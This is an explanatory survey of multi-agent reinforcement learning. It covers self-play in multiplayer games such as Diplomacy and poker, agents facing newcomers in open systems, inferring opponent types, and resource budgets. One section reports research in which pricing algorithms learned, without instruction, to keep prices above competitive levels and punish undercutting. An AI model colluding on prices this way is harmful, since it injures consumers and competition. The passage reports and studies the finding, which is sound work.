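Player A gains in the three-way duel by staying out of a fight, and would gain more if the fight also used up the others' ammunition. But staying out isn't always safe in Offense-Defense, a small game that MacQueen and Wright (2023) describe in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*.

Two rivals each choose whether to attack the other or a bystander, and the bystander chooses whether to relax or defend. An attack on a relaxed bystander takes one point from it. A rival that attacks the bystander loses a point if the other rival attacks it. If the rivals attack each other, the attacks cancel out. A bystander that defends always ends with zero points.

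When the bystander relaxes, the results are:

| What the rivals do | Bystander | Rival 1 | Rival 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack each other | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rival 1 attacks the bystander, rival 2 attacks rival 1 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Both attack the bystander | −2 | +1 | +1 |

The top row is an equilibrium. A rival that attacked the bystander instead would gain one point and lose another, so it has no reason to switch. The bystander has no reason to defend, because nobody is attacking it.

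The middle row is an example of kingmaking, in which a player who can't improve their own result decides who else does well. Rival 1's switch moves a point from the bystander to rival 2, and rival 1 still ends with zero. A person might switch out of gratitude or spite. A trained agent gets the same reward either way, so it might switch because of its random starting values.

In the bottom row, the bystander loses two points with a strategy that was part of an equilibrium. Defending carries no penalty and would have protected it completely. But if the rivals always attack each other in training, defending and relaxing earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour defending.

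### More than one equilibrium

The heads-or-tails game has equilibria besides coin-flipping. If everyone always picks heads, nobody can gain by switching alone, and the same is true of tails. An agent that learned to always pick heads would lose 2 every round against two agents that learned to always pick tails. All three would be playing equilibrium strategies, but from different equilibria.

In *Securing Equal Share*, Ge, Wang and colleagues (2024) use this game at half the stakes to show the problem with self-play from scratch. The agent never sees its future opponents, so it cannot find out which equilibrium they have settled on. More training only makes it better at its own equilibrium.

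In the Lemonade Stand Game, which Brown and Sandholm discuss, each player picks a point on a ring and tries to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, and rotating it gives another, so there are infinitely many. If players each work out an equilibrium separately, the points they choose will almost certainly not be evenly spaced.

Players can also come to depend on a shared signal. Two drivers who obey a traffic light never collide, although each drives through half the time. If the light fails and each still goes half the time, at random, both will be in the junction a quarter of the time. MacQueen and Wright point out that agents that learn together can get such a signal from their shared history. An agent that then meets strangers loses the signal, and its strategy may no longer make sense.

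When *Provable Memory Efficient Self-Play Algorithm for Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends its method to many players, it has to distinguish three kinds of equilibrium that coincide in two-player zero-sum games. Two of the three allow shared signals. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (2025) notes that in general-sum games, different equilibria can give a player different payoffs, and a mixture of two equilibria need not be an equilibrium. In the heads-or-tails game, for example, all heads and all tails are both equilibria, but if every player picks heads a quarter of the time, each would do better by always picking tails.

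### Diplomacy with two players and with seven

Diplomacy, a board game about war in Europe, is the clearest test of how the same learning method performs with two players and with many. In the full game, seven powers compete for 34 supply centres, and whoever controls 18 wins. Everyone moves at once, and a unit can support another player's attack or defence. Only one player can win outright, but it is hard to get far without help. Experienced players often join forces to stop a leader from reaching 18, so many of their games end in draws. Researchers mostly use the "no-press" version, in which players can communicate only through their moves.

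Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA only on games against itself. They began with a two-player version, France against Austria, on the full map. In 26 games against top human players, DORA won all 13 as Austria and averaged 73% as France, the harder side.

Even here, the minimax guarantee held only roughly, because DORA's strategy only approximates an equilibrium. Although DORA was superhuman against people, an opponent trained specifically to beat a frozen copy of it won about 90% of their games.

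The researchers then trained DORA on the seven-player game and tested it by placing one agent among six copies of another. The score for a drawn game depends on the squares of the players' supply-centre counts, and an equal share is one seventh (14.3%). SearchBot, an older agent, had learned from human games and looked one move ahead. A third agent started from human games, then improved by self-play.

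| Single agent | The other six | Single agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from the second run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Agent started from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Agent started from human games | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | Agent started from human games | 2.2% |

Outsiders got almost nothing when they played against DORA and its copies, but a single DORA agent among six SearchBots got less than an equal share. Two DORA runs differed only in their random seed, yet a single agent from either run did badly among six from the other. Lanctot and colleagues' laser-tag players similarly did badly when they swapped partners.

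Bakhtin and colleagues think the runs settled on different equilibria. Two allies attacking a third player must agree on which unit attacks and which supports it, because an order to support the wrong move is useless. Either arrangement works if both allies expect it. An agent that expects a different arrangement from its ally will fail to coordinate, even if its plan is sensible.

The results fit that explanation but don't prove it. The drop could also come from a lone agent facing six players that are used to one another, or from the full game being more complicated than the two-player version. But DORA played very well against one human on the same map, with an enormous number of possible moves, so the difficulty of choosing moves can't easily explain the whole drop.

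### Learning which equilibrium people play

A follow-up project gave the agent information about human habits. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, first trained a network to imitate human players. They then used self-play in which each simulated player i tried to maximise

uᵢ(π) − λ · D(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ)

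Here uᵢ is the ordinary expected reward, πᵢ is the player's own policy and τᵢ is the human-imitating one. D measures how far apart those two policies are, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions. A large λ makes the player stay close to human habits, and a small one lets it concentrate on winning. During training, the simulated players used a range of λ values, so the agent practised among players that were human-like to different degrees. In actual games, the agent used a small λ.

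The two versions of the resulting agent, Diplodocus, then entered a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had one agent and six humans, who knew that one player was an agent but not which one. Among the 43 participants who played at least five games, the two versions ranked first and third, with average scores of 27% and 26%. DORA came 32nd, with 13%. Another agent, trained to beat imitations of human players, came sixth, with 23%.

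The agents' averages have standard errors of three or four percentage points, so the tournament doesn't establish that Diplodocus is better than the best people. But the gap between Diplodocus and DORA is large, and it also appeared in games among agents, where the Diplodocus versions scored 29% and 28% and DORA scored 13%.

Human data helped by showing the agent which habits to expect from other players. Starting self-play from human games was less effective, because the agent drifted away from those habits as it trained. Pulling the agent towards the imitation policy throughout training prevented most of that drift. This method requires records of the kind of players the agent will face, so records of human games would be less useful if the other players were new AI agents with habits of their own.

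### Poker without a guarantee

Self-play from scratch can still work very well with more than two players. Pluribus, Brown and Sandholm's program for six-player no-limit Texas hold'em, learned without any human games and beat elite professionals in 2019.

Pluribus, a six-player poker program, was trained using counterfactual regret minimization. After each simulated hand, the program calculates how much more it would have won with each action it could have taken. It adds the difference to a running total for that action, called its regret, and plays actions with higher regret more often in later hands. In two-player zero-sum games, the average strategy converges to a Nash equilibrium, but no such result applies with six players. Training took eight days on a single 64-core server, at an estimated cost of $144.

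During a game, Pluribus improves on this basic strategy by searching ahead. The search allows for the fact that each player may continue with the basic strategy or with one of three variants: more folding, more calling or more raising. Pluribus doesn't adapt to its opponents' habits.

Carnegie Mellon University reports two tests of Pluribus. In the first, it played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, drawn from a group of 13 who had each won more than $1 million at poker. In the second, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus. Pluribus won both. The first test is more informative because none of Pluribus's opponents were copies of itself, as was the case when DORA played among the SearchBots.

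One likely reason for the difference is that poker offers few chances to cooperate. Players may not collude, and the game has no move like an order to support another player's attack. Many hands also quickly come down to two players because the others fold.

### Games that nearly split into pairs

MacQueen and Wright turn this intuition into a condition under which self-play keeps a guarantee. Some games with many players are really collections of two-player games, in which each player's total is a sum:

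uᵢ(s) = Σⱼ uᵢⱼ(sᵢ, sⱼ)

Here sᵢ is player i's strategy, and uᵢⱼ is player i's payoff from the separate game with player j. One rival's effect on your payoff therefore never depends on what another rival is doing.

Your payoff in the heads-or-tails game can't be written as a sum of separate two-player payoffs. Suppose you pick heads and one rival changes from tails to heads. If the other rival has tails, your payoff rises from −2 to 1. If the other rival has heads, it falls from 1 to 0. In a sum of two-player payoffs, the change would have the same effect whatever the other rival picked.

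Splitting a game into pairs isn't enough by itself, since Offense-Defense splits perfectly into three zero-sum games and the bystander can still lose two points. The game's equilibrium holds only because each rival is occupied with the other. The game between a rival and the relaxed bystander isn't in equilibrium on its own, because the rival would gain a point by attacking. So MacQueen and Wright also require that an equilibrium of the whole game be close to an equilibrium in every pair.

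They define a player's vulnerability as the difference between the result the player expects from training and the worst result that new opponents can cause:

Vulᵢ = uᵢ(s) − min uᵢ(sᵢ, s′₋ᵢ)

The minimum runs over all the strategies s′₋ᵢ that the other players might use, provided they choose independently. For n players, the bound is

Vulᵢ ≤ (n − 1)γ + 2δ

In this bound, δ is the largest error in any player's payoff when you replace the real game with the closest game that splits into zero-sum pairs, and γ is the most a player could gain by switching strategy in any one of those pairs. If both are zero, self-play is as safe as with two players. In Offense-Defense, δ is 0 and γ is 1, so the bound with three players is 2, which is exactly what the bystander can lose.

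MacQueen and Wright tested whether poker is close to such a game using a three-player version of Leduc poker, which has eight cards and two rounds of betting. They trained strategies by self-play from different random starting points and looked for a split that fitted the situations those strategies reached. On average, δ was 0.009 and γ was 0.004, which gives a bound of about 0.026. In each run, the bound was between 1.9 and 3.1 times the largest loss they measured when strategies from different training runs played each other. Both δ and γ were much higher in a small version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players rely on conventions.

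These figures apply only to opponents that also learned by self-play, so they don't rule out losses to a player who sets out to exploit the agent. MacQueen and Wright conjecture that Pluribus worked because good players of full Texas hold'em also stay in a part of the game that nearly splits into pairs. An invented card game shows how this could happen. Folding good cards is never sensible in that game, and although the full game doesn't split into pairs, it does once players stop making that move. Texas hold'em is too large for their check, so their explanation remains a conjecture.

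### Aiming for an equal share

Ge and colleagues look for a goal to replace equilibrium. In a game with the same rules for all n players and a fixed total payoff C, they want an agent to get at least an equal share, C/n, on average. No strategy can achieve even this modest goal against every possible group of opponents.

They find that it is possible when the opponents all use the same strategy and don't change it too quickly. The agent must also learn what that strategy is. The partners who match each other with a secret coin flip do use the same strategy, since they both play heads or both play tails in each round. But they change too quickly for anyone to follow, and the third player loses.

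The requirement that all opponents use the same strategy is less restrictive than it sounds. If an agent repeatedly joins tables of n players, with its opponents drawn at random from N people, its average payoff is almost the same as if every opponent used the average strategy of the whole group. With payoffs between −1 and 1, the difference is at most 2(n − 2)²/N per game, which is 0.0032 for a six-player table and 10,000 people. The result wouldn't apply to a small market or a battle in which the same few parties keep meeting.

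If the opponents' strategy is fixed, a standard method called Hedge is enough. It raises the probability of actions that would have done well so far, and its average shortfall from an equal share shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of games. If the opponents change strategy at a moderate speed, copying an opponent's last action can work better than trying to outsmart them.

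Ge and colleagues compared Hedge with simplified versions of the self-play methods behind several successful game programs. In the heads-or-tails game at half stakes, both opponents always picked heads 49% of the time and tails 51%, so tails was the better choice, though it earned only 0.01 per game. Hedge chose tails in every run, while self-play from scratch settled on heads in 52 of 100 runs. A version of self-play that started from the opponents' strategy settled on heads in 48, and versions that were also pulled back towards that strategy did so in 42 to 50.

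In a second game, with higher stakes, 30 players choose A, B or C. Option C is the best if few players choose A, but the worst if more than a fifth of them do. The opponents chose A about 40% of the time, so B was the best choice. Every self-play version settled on C and lost 12.67 per game, while Hedge chose B and gained 1.00. When a self-play agent plays copies of itself, they can all stop choosing A, which makes C the best option, but the actual opponents kept choosing A.

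These games show that self-play can fail even when it starts from a perfect copy of the opponents' strategy. Ge and colleagues designed them to expose this weakness, so the results aren't evidence that self-play usually fails this badly. One of the failing versions of self-play closely resembles the training behind Diplodocus, so success in Diplomacy may not carry over to other games. Some opponents can exploit Hedge too. In the heads-or-tails game, opponents who know that it always picks tails can both pick heads and take the maximum from it in every round.

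### Pricing algorithms and additional rivals

The same problem affects markets where algorithms set prices. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated sellers that learned by trial and error, without communicating or being told to collude. Pairs of sellers learned to keep prices well above the competitive level. If one cut its price, the other punished it with a period of low prices, and then both gradually raised prices again.

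Adding competitors reduced the collusion, but it remained substantial with three or four sellers. Simple arithmetic would suggest some reduction. If identical sellers split a market equally, one that slightly undercuts the rest can take nearly all of it for a while, which roughly doubles its profit when there are two sellers and quadruples it when there are four. Punishment also becomes less precise, because with three sellers a retaliatory price cut hurts one that did nothing wrong as well as the one that cheated.

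The sellers in those larger markets had learned together from the start, so their results show the effect of having more rivals during training, not of a newcomer arriving after two sellers have finished learning. In experiments by Eschenbaum and colleagues, collusion vanished when sellers met rivals from other training runs. This suggests that a newcomer could be more disruptive than an extra rival present from the start, because the sellers would not have trained with it.

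Eschenbaum and colleagues attribute the breakdown to the very large number of strategies available to their sellers, which let each pair settle on a highly specific arrangement. When they reduced that number by restricting what the sellers could observe, collusion survived meetings with unfamiliar rivals. Sellers that kept learning after the switch then colluded less than those whose strategies stayed fixed. The researchers suggest that companies could achieve the same effect as the restriction by adopting similar high-level designs for their algorithms.

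## What an agent can do with an actor it has no input for

A policy responds only to what its inputs describe. For example, the inputs of a duelling agent in an open field might be its own health, the position and health of one opponent, and a map of obstacles. The agent has learned to shoot at an opponent within 5 metres and otherwise to advance, using obstacles as cover. Its usual opponent, Red, is 10 metres to the north when a newcomer, Green, appears 4 metres to the east. The network has no input for Green, so what the agent does next depends on the code that fills in the inputs.

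If that code looks up Red by name, it leaves Green out of the agent's inputs. The agent then advances on Red with its side exposed to Green. When Green shoots, the agent's health falls, but nothing in its inputs shows where the shot came from.

If the code looks for enemies instead, it has to fit two of them into one slot. If it picks the nearer one, the agent shoots at Green, which may well be right. But if Red comes within 3 metres, the slot switches to Red, and a single opponent appears to jump from east to north in one step. Averaging the two positions would be worse, because it gives a point 2 metres east and 5 metres north, where nobody is standing. That point is 5.4 metres away, so the agent holds its fire even though Green is within range.

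The code might also put every solid thing except Red on the obstacle map. The agent would then treat Green as an obstacle and might take cover behind it, because obstacles never fired in training.

### What can change in an open system

In an open system, the actors, their tasks or their abilities can change while the system runs. *Decision Making in Open Multiagent Systems* (Eck, Soh and Doshi, 2023) distinguishes three kinds of openness, which firefighting robots can illustrate. Under agent openness, robots leave to refill their tanks or new ones arrive. Under task openness, fires start and go out. Under type openness, which later papers also call frame openness, a robot's abilities or goals change while it remains in the system, perhaps because damage has shortened its range. According to the research group's website, OASYS, type openness is less understood than the other two.

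Green's arrival is a case of agent openness, but research on agent openness often covers milder cases. In *Individual Planning in Open and Typed Agent Systems*, for example, agents may leave and come back, but no new ones enter.

Saleh Abadi, Eck and Soh (2026), in *TANDEM*, build on a formal model of agent openness called the open Dec-POMDP (a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process). It has a population N of agents, of whom only a subset I is active at any step. One function governs how everything changes:

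φ(s′, o′, I′ | a, s, I)

The model gives the probability of the next state s′, the agents' next observations o′ and the next active group I′, given the state s, the active agents I and their actions a. If N = {1, 2, 3} and robot 2 runs dry, I changes from {1, 2, 3} to {1, 3}, and only robots 1 and 3 act and observe until robot 2 returns. Saleh Abadi and colleagues extend the model to task openness by adding the current tasks to the state and making each agent's available actions depend on them.

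The model still leaves out much of what makes a third party difficult. The designers list the population N in advance, so no newcomer can come from outside it. All agents also share one reward, so none can be a rival or a bystander with its own interests.

### Networks that accept a list of actors

The simplest way to handle additional actors is to reserve empty input slots for them, a method called padding, but the number of slots limits how many actors the agent can take in. Graph and attention networks avoid this limit by taking a list of actors as input. They run the same small network on every actor and combine the results, for example by weighted average, into a vector whose length doesn't depend on the number of actors.

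Rahman, Höpner and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Open Ad Hoc Teamwork Using Graph-based Policy Learning*, applied this idea to ad hoc teamwork, in which an agent has to cooperate with partners it hasn't trained with. In their open version, partners enter and leave without notice. Their method, GPL, first summarises each actor's past behaviour as a list of numbers, which stands for its type. It then predicts each actor's next action, and it estimates the learner's future reward as

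Q(s, a) = Σⱼ Qⱼ(aⱼ) + Σⱼₖ Qⱼₖ(aⱼ, aₖ)

The first sum has a term for each actor's own action, and the second has one for each pair of actors. GPL averages these terms over the predicted actions and picks the learner's best move. Five actors with eight actions each have 32,768 joint actions but only ten pairs, so this takes much less computation than going through every combination.

This sum is more flexible than the separate two-player games in MacQueen and Wright's condition, because it includes pairs that don't involve the learner. It can represent the heads-or-tails payoff, with a term for whether the two rivals match, but not a crate that moves only when three agents lift together, since no pair has any effect alone. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that the restriction could hurt performance in some environments.

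The learner trained with at most three agents per team and was tested with up to five. In the foraging game, agents combine their strength to collect objects. In Wolfpack, at least two hunters have to corner a prey. In FortAttack, the learner helps defend a fort, and the attacking team also grows to five.

| Method | Foraging | Wolfpack | FortAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPL, Q-learning version | 2.32 | 36.36 | 14.20 |
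| Graph network with predicted actions as extra inputs | 1.80 | 30.87 | 8.12 |
| Graph network alone | 2.07 | 8.88 | 7.01 |
| Padded inputs | 1.41 | 20.57 | −3.51 |

GPL had the highest average return in all three games. Much of its advantage came from predicting what the other agents would do and using those predictions to value its own moves. Accepting a list wasn't enough by itself, since in Wolfpack the plain graph network did far worse than padding.

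The extra agents also came from the same pool of types in training and testing, so the test had more actors but no new types. *Multi-Robot Open Adaptive Teaming Across Unseen Environments, Partners, and Scales* (2026) sets a harder test, in which robots chase evaders alongside partners they never trained with, who may join or leave partway through. A second version keeps three pursuers and two evaders throughout, so comparing the two versions shows how much of the difficulty comes from the changing team.

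Sometimes an agent can handle a change in team membership that never occurred in its training. In *One Policy, Many Bodies* (2026), teams kept the same members throughout each training episode. In a demonstration, five agents were carrying a round table when one let go and walked off. The other four spread out around the rim and carried the table to its destination. The policy reads the list of teammates at every step, so the remaining agents could continue as a team of four, a size used in training.

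These are all cooperative tasks. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) notes that the vast majority of ad hoc teamwork research gives the agent and its partners a common reward. *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a broader problem, with unknown kinds of partner in varying numbers, but still uses a team reward. A newcomer with a different goal would fit into the network's list, but the network would not have been trained to deal with it.

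### PLATO's list of fires

In *PLATO* (Saleh Abadi, Soh and colleagues, 2026), the list covers tasks as well as agents. Firefighters stand at fixed points on a grid. At each step, a firefighter either fights a fire within range or does nothing. Putting out a fire of size s earns 2ˢ points, and letting it burn out loses the same amount. A firefighter whose tank is empty leaves until the tank has refilled.

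The policy first summarizes the team by the mean, variance, minimum and maximum of each feature, such as how much water each member has left. It then scores each current fire, and the option of doing nothing, against that summary and turns the scores into probabilities, so a new fire doesn't require a spare output in the network. For example, if fire A scores 2, fire B scores 1 and doing nothing scores 0, the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. If a fire C then appears with a score of 2, they become 40% for A, 15% for B, 5% for doing nothing and 40% for C.

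The summary can lose information. A team with a full tank near the fire and an empty one far away has the same means, variances and extremes as a team with the tanks swapped. A variant in the paper's appendix encodes each teammate as a whole before combining the encodings, which can preserve the difference.

Another limit is that a new option never reverses the policy's preference between two old ones if the team summary is unchanged. Option A stays 2.7 times as likely as option B whether or not option C is there. That is reasonable for fires but wrong for the three-way duel, where player A should fire into the ground while both rivals are standing and shoot at B once C is out. A policy like this couldn't learn both behaviors if it listed rivals only as targets. The rivals would also have to appear in the summary of agents.

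Saleh Abadi and colleagues compared PLATO with other learning methods and with simple rules. On the largest training grid, which had six firefighters, the average returns were:

| Method | Nothing changes | Fires spread | New fires start at random | Both, with unreliable refills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLATO | 12.00 | 19.47 | 228.81 | 149.35 |
| DICG, a learning method with padded inputs | 12.00 | 12.11 | 128.63 | 74.39 |
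| Always fight the strongest fire | 12.00 | 7.68 | 161.24 | 80.64 |

PLATO did best in every setting where something changed. A one-line rule also beat the padded method in the two hardest settings. Returns are higher in the last two columns partly because more fires give more chances to score.

PLATO's results were mixed on grids it hadn't trained on. After training on a 3×3 grid, it outscored the other methods on a 5×5 grid in all three changing settings. After training on a 2×3 grid, it scored only 4.95 in the hardest 3×3 setting, while DICG scored 25.31. The team in these tests was the same as in training. The design can accept a new firefighter without a reserved slot, but no test added a new firefighter.

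### Credit for work by agents who leave

Learning is also harder when agents join and leave, because the learner has to work out which agent's actions earned a reward, a problem called credit assignment. Suppose robot 2 fights a fire for four turns and leaves to refill, and the fire goes out just after robot 4 arrives. A method that credits whoever is present will reward robot 4 for robot 2's work.

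Saleh Abadi and Soh (2025), in *Challenges in Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Agent Systems*, trained two standard methods on a small firefighting grid for 160,000 episodes. They used padding, which they describe as a workaround. Both methods earned the highest rewards when nothing changed. Rewards fell when agents came and went, fell further when fires did, and were lowest when abilities changed as well. Training also took about 1.2 times as long. Saleh Abadi and Soh attribute these results to misassigned credit, and the unstable learning curves fit that explanation. But extra fires and absent firefighters would lower rewards even if every agent were credited correctly.

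TANDEM addresses a related difficulty. Many team methods train with a critic, a network that sees the whole state and predicts future reward, but the agents later have to act without it. TANDEM uses its critic twice at each step, once with the full state and once with everything the agent can't see hidden. This produces two estimates of an action's advantage, A_G from the full view and A_W from the agent's own view. If they have the same sign, training uses A_W. Otherwise it mixes them:

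A = χ · A_G + (1 − χ) · A_W, where χ = tanh(−A_G · A_W / m)

m measures how much the product of the two estimates varies within the batch. Suppose an action looks good from a robot's own view (A_W = 0.4), but the full view shows it was bad (A_G = −0.6), perhaps because a teammate was about to run dry. With m = 0.2, χ is 0.83 and the mixed advantage is −0.43, so training discourages the action.

Saleh Abadi and colleagues tested TANDEM in nine settings, and it had the highest average return in eight. In one firefighting setting with changing agents and fires, TANDEM scored 290.1, the next-best method scored 284.5, and TANDEM with χ fixed at zero scored 272.6. In a faster-changing version, removing the mixing made no significant difference. A standard method scored slightly higher than TANDEM in that version (315.3 to 306.6), but that difference wasn't significant either. Each comparison used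 a single random seed for training, so the results don't show how much scores would vary between training runs.

TANDEM's critic accepts any number of agents, but the network that chooses actions needs a code identifying the agent, with one position for each agent on the team. An additional firefighter would have no code.

### Guessing what kind of actor has arrived

An agent that can observe a newcomer still has to work out how it will behave. One approach starts with a set of known types, each a complete rule for choosing actions, and updates the probability of each type θ with Bayes' rule:

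P(θ | a₁ … aₜ) ∝ P(θ) · π_θ(a₁) · … · π_θ(aₜ)

The agent multiplies the prior probability P(θ) by the probability that type θ would have taken each action observed so far, then plans against the likely types. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) notes that a few observations are often enough when the true type, or one close to it, is in the set. Suppose an aggressor attacks on 80% of turns and a peaceful type on 20%, and both are equally likely at first. After four attacks in five turns, the probability that the actor is an aggressor is 98.5%.

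Suppose the newcomer is an opportunist who attacks on 60% of turns, a type that isn't in the set. After ten turns with six attacks, the agent puts the probability of an aggressor at 94%. After 50 turns with 30 attacks, it puts it at 99.9999%. More evidence makes the agent more confident in a wrong answer, because Bayes' rule compares the types in the set only with each other, and the aggressor is the closer match of the two.

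*Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) discusses a 1993 proof that predictions converge to the truth if the beliefs give positive probability to every event that can really happen. The example doesn't meet this condition, even though both known types sometimes attack and sometimes don't, because the condition also covers long-run events. The opportunist is certain to keep attacking on 60% of turns forever, which has zero probability under either known type.

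The usual fix is to reserve some probability for the actor being none of the known types. For example, the agent might give this possibility 2%, split the rest equally between the known types, and assume that an actor of unknown type attacks half the time.

| Turns (attacks) | Aggressor, two types only | Aggressor, with the reserve | "None of these" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (6) | 94.1% | 86.4% | 8.2% |
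| 50 (30) | 99.9999% | 26.4% | 73.6% |
| 100 (60) | over 99.9999% | 0.5% | 99.5% |

The reserve works, but so slowly that after ten turns the agent would still act as if it faced an aggressor. A larger reserve would react sooner, but it would also make the agent slower to recognise a type it does know. "None of these" doesn't predict the opportunist correctly either, so the agent needs something sensible to do once it stops trusting its types. Defending would be good enough with the bystander in Offense-Defense, but not every game has a safe move.

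Albrecht and colleagues offer a different check, a statistical test run during play. It tests whether a type fits the observed actions at all, rather than whether it fits better than the other types. They also show that an agent can sometimes complete its task with inaccurate types. *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination* (2015) adds a type that the agent learns during play. The agent predicts that a player will do what it did in similar situations, giving more weight to recent ones. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) considers how much an agent should rely on its beliefs about players' types when those beliefs may be wrong.

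### Noticing a change and replanning

An agent can also monitor its predictions of the world as a whole and raise an alarm if events keep happening that its model gave a low probability. This could help even the duelling agent whose inputs omit Green. The agent's health falls while Red is out of range, which its model didn't predict. But the agent can't locate Green from the alarm, and learning more won't help unless the programmers add an input or Green leaves some trace in the existing ones.

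The Monopoly agent in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* had much better information. It could read some rules, such as rents, from the state of the game, and it inferred others from results. For the dice, it started with expected odds and updated them after every roll, so learning new odds takes time. If its starting odds count as ten rolls of each face and a loaded die then lands on six in 30 of the next 60 rolls, its estimate for a six is (10 + 30) / 120, or 33%, when the true figure is about 50%.

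The agent looked only one move ahead. It valued each resulting position by adding up its assets, the rent it expected to gain or lose over the short and long term, and the benefit of completing a colour set. Rents, dice odds and set sizes were parameters of this formula, so correcting one changed the agent's next decision without retraining. It also refused moves that risked bankruptcy.

| Change to the game | Trials with correct detection | Games won | Best competitor's wins |
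|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76.5% | 63.6% |
| Rents, rates and similar values (medium) | 90% | 94.4% | 68.5% |
| Rents, rates and similar values (hard) | 75% | 61.5% | 46.2% |
| Positions and colours of properties (hard) | 32% | 81.6% | 67.7% |
| New classes of property or action (hard) | 48% | 28.9% | 43.2% |

The agent detected the hard board changes in only a third of trials but still won more often than in the ordinary game. It detected new classes more often but lost most of those games. This is likely because the formula had a place for every rent and position but none for a new kind of property or action. The evaluators kept the details of the changes secret, so this is hard to confirm. If this explanation is right, replanning moved the problem of the missing slot from the network's inputs to the planner's formula.

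Agents that relearn by trial and error adapt more slowly, and some never do. In *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, Balloch (2024) used grid worlds where the agent can discover a change only by running into it. In one, a door that used to open with a yellow key needs a blue one. Performance often collapsed and then recovered with further training. In another, lava that used to kill the agent becomes safe and offers a shortcut. Agents trained with some methods never found the shortcut, since an agent that has learned to avoid lava rarely tests it. An agent that always attacks newcomers could miss a potential ally in the same way.

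Balloch also built WorldCloner, which learns explicit rules for how the world works, revises them when they fail, and practises in a simulation based on the new rules. When the lava became safe, WorldCloner adapted faster than ordinary reinforcement learning did, while Dreamer, a neural world model, never found the shortcut. Dreamer adapted faster than WorldCloner when the key changed.

### When the first encounter is decisive

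Agents might be able to adapt to newcomers without broad training. The designers of the Monopoly agent had a good reason to rely on adaptation, because they didn't know which changes were coming and so couldn't train for them in advance. No training set will include every possible newcomer.

But agents in their test could recover from early losses, because each trial had 100 games. If a change appeared in game 51, an agent could lose five games, win 80% of the remaining 45, and still win 72% of the games from then on, whereas in a single game it would have lost.

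An agent is much less likely to adapt if a loss also ends its chance to learn. Suppose it has a 70% chance of surviving each encounter with a new kind of opponent and needs five encounters to adapt. Only 0.7⁵, or 17%, of such agents would survive all five. Copies that share what they learn would do better, but someone would still have to bear the early losses, as with the fighter-jet agent that kept sending aircraft along the same route.

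The opportunist example has the same problem on a smaller scale. The agent needs roughly 50 turns to decide that its opponent is neither of the known types, which is fine in a long trading relationship but too slow for a ten-turn fight. Until then, it acts on its earlier training and whatever fallback its designers chose.

GPL suggests that training and adapting are not entirely separate options. It adjusts to each partner during play, without further training, because partners of different types kept arriving and leaving while it learned. This adaptation is fast enough for a first encounter, but it depends on training that included newcomers.

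## What happens when fuel, ammunition, money or time run short

An agent can usually observe a shortage more easily than the arrival of a new actor, because many simulators already count missiles, fuel or cash. But the agent also has to have learned what the resource is worth.

### The price of a resource

Let R be the total reward in one run, C the amount of the resource that the agent uses, and B its budget. In a constrained decision problem, the aim is to find the policy that achieves

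max E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ B

A common method turns the limit into a price. *Power-Budgeted Underwater Vehicle Control via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which applies the method to underwater robots with limited power, uses the expression

L(π, λ) = E[R] − λ(E[C] − B), with λ ≥ 0

The multiplier λ is the penalty for each unit of the resource used. The policy π learns to maximise its reward minus the total penalty. After each batch of runs, the algorithm raises λ if average use was above the budget and lowers it, but never below zero, if use was under. Designers could instead fix the penalty for using power, but they would have to guess the right size for every vehicle and task.

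Under standard conditions, the best λ also equals the extra reward from one more unit of budget, as *CLAUSE* (2025) notes for a system that searches databases under limits on time and text. If the supply is unlimited, one more unit adds no reward, so λ is zero.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a factory that can use dirty or clean energy under a carbon budget of 31.35. A learner with no carbon limit earned 257.8 but used 99.08 units of carbon, more than three times the budget. A second learner started with a carbon price of zero, which rose to about 1.40 during training, close to the theoretical value of 1.20. It earned 178.4 and used 28.44 units, so it stayed within the budget but would look worse than the first learner in any test that ignored carbon.

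### Four missiles and three targets

Suppose an agent has to destroy three targets that don't shoot back. A missile fired from long range hits 30% of the time. The agent can also fly closer first, which takes five turns per target and raises the hit rate to 80%. Each shot takes one turn, and the agent loses a point for every turn until all three are destroyed.

| | Fire from long range | Close in first |
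|---|---|---|
| Unlimited missiles: targets destroyed | 3 | 3 |
| Unlimited missiles: average turns | 10 | 18.75 |
| Unlimited missiles: average missiles used | 10 | 3.75 |
| Four missiles: average targets destroyed | 1.19 | 2.79 |
| Four missiles: chance of destroying all three | 8% | 82% |

With unlimited missiles, firing early and closing in before firing both always succeed, but firing early is nearly twice as fast, so training favours it. With four missiles and a hit rate of p, the average number of targets destroyed is 4p − p⁴. The second term subtracts the surplus hit when all four missiles would hit, since there are only three targets. Under this limit, the agent that fires early destroys, on average, fewer than half as many targets as the one that closes in.

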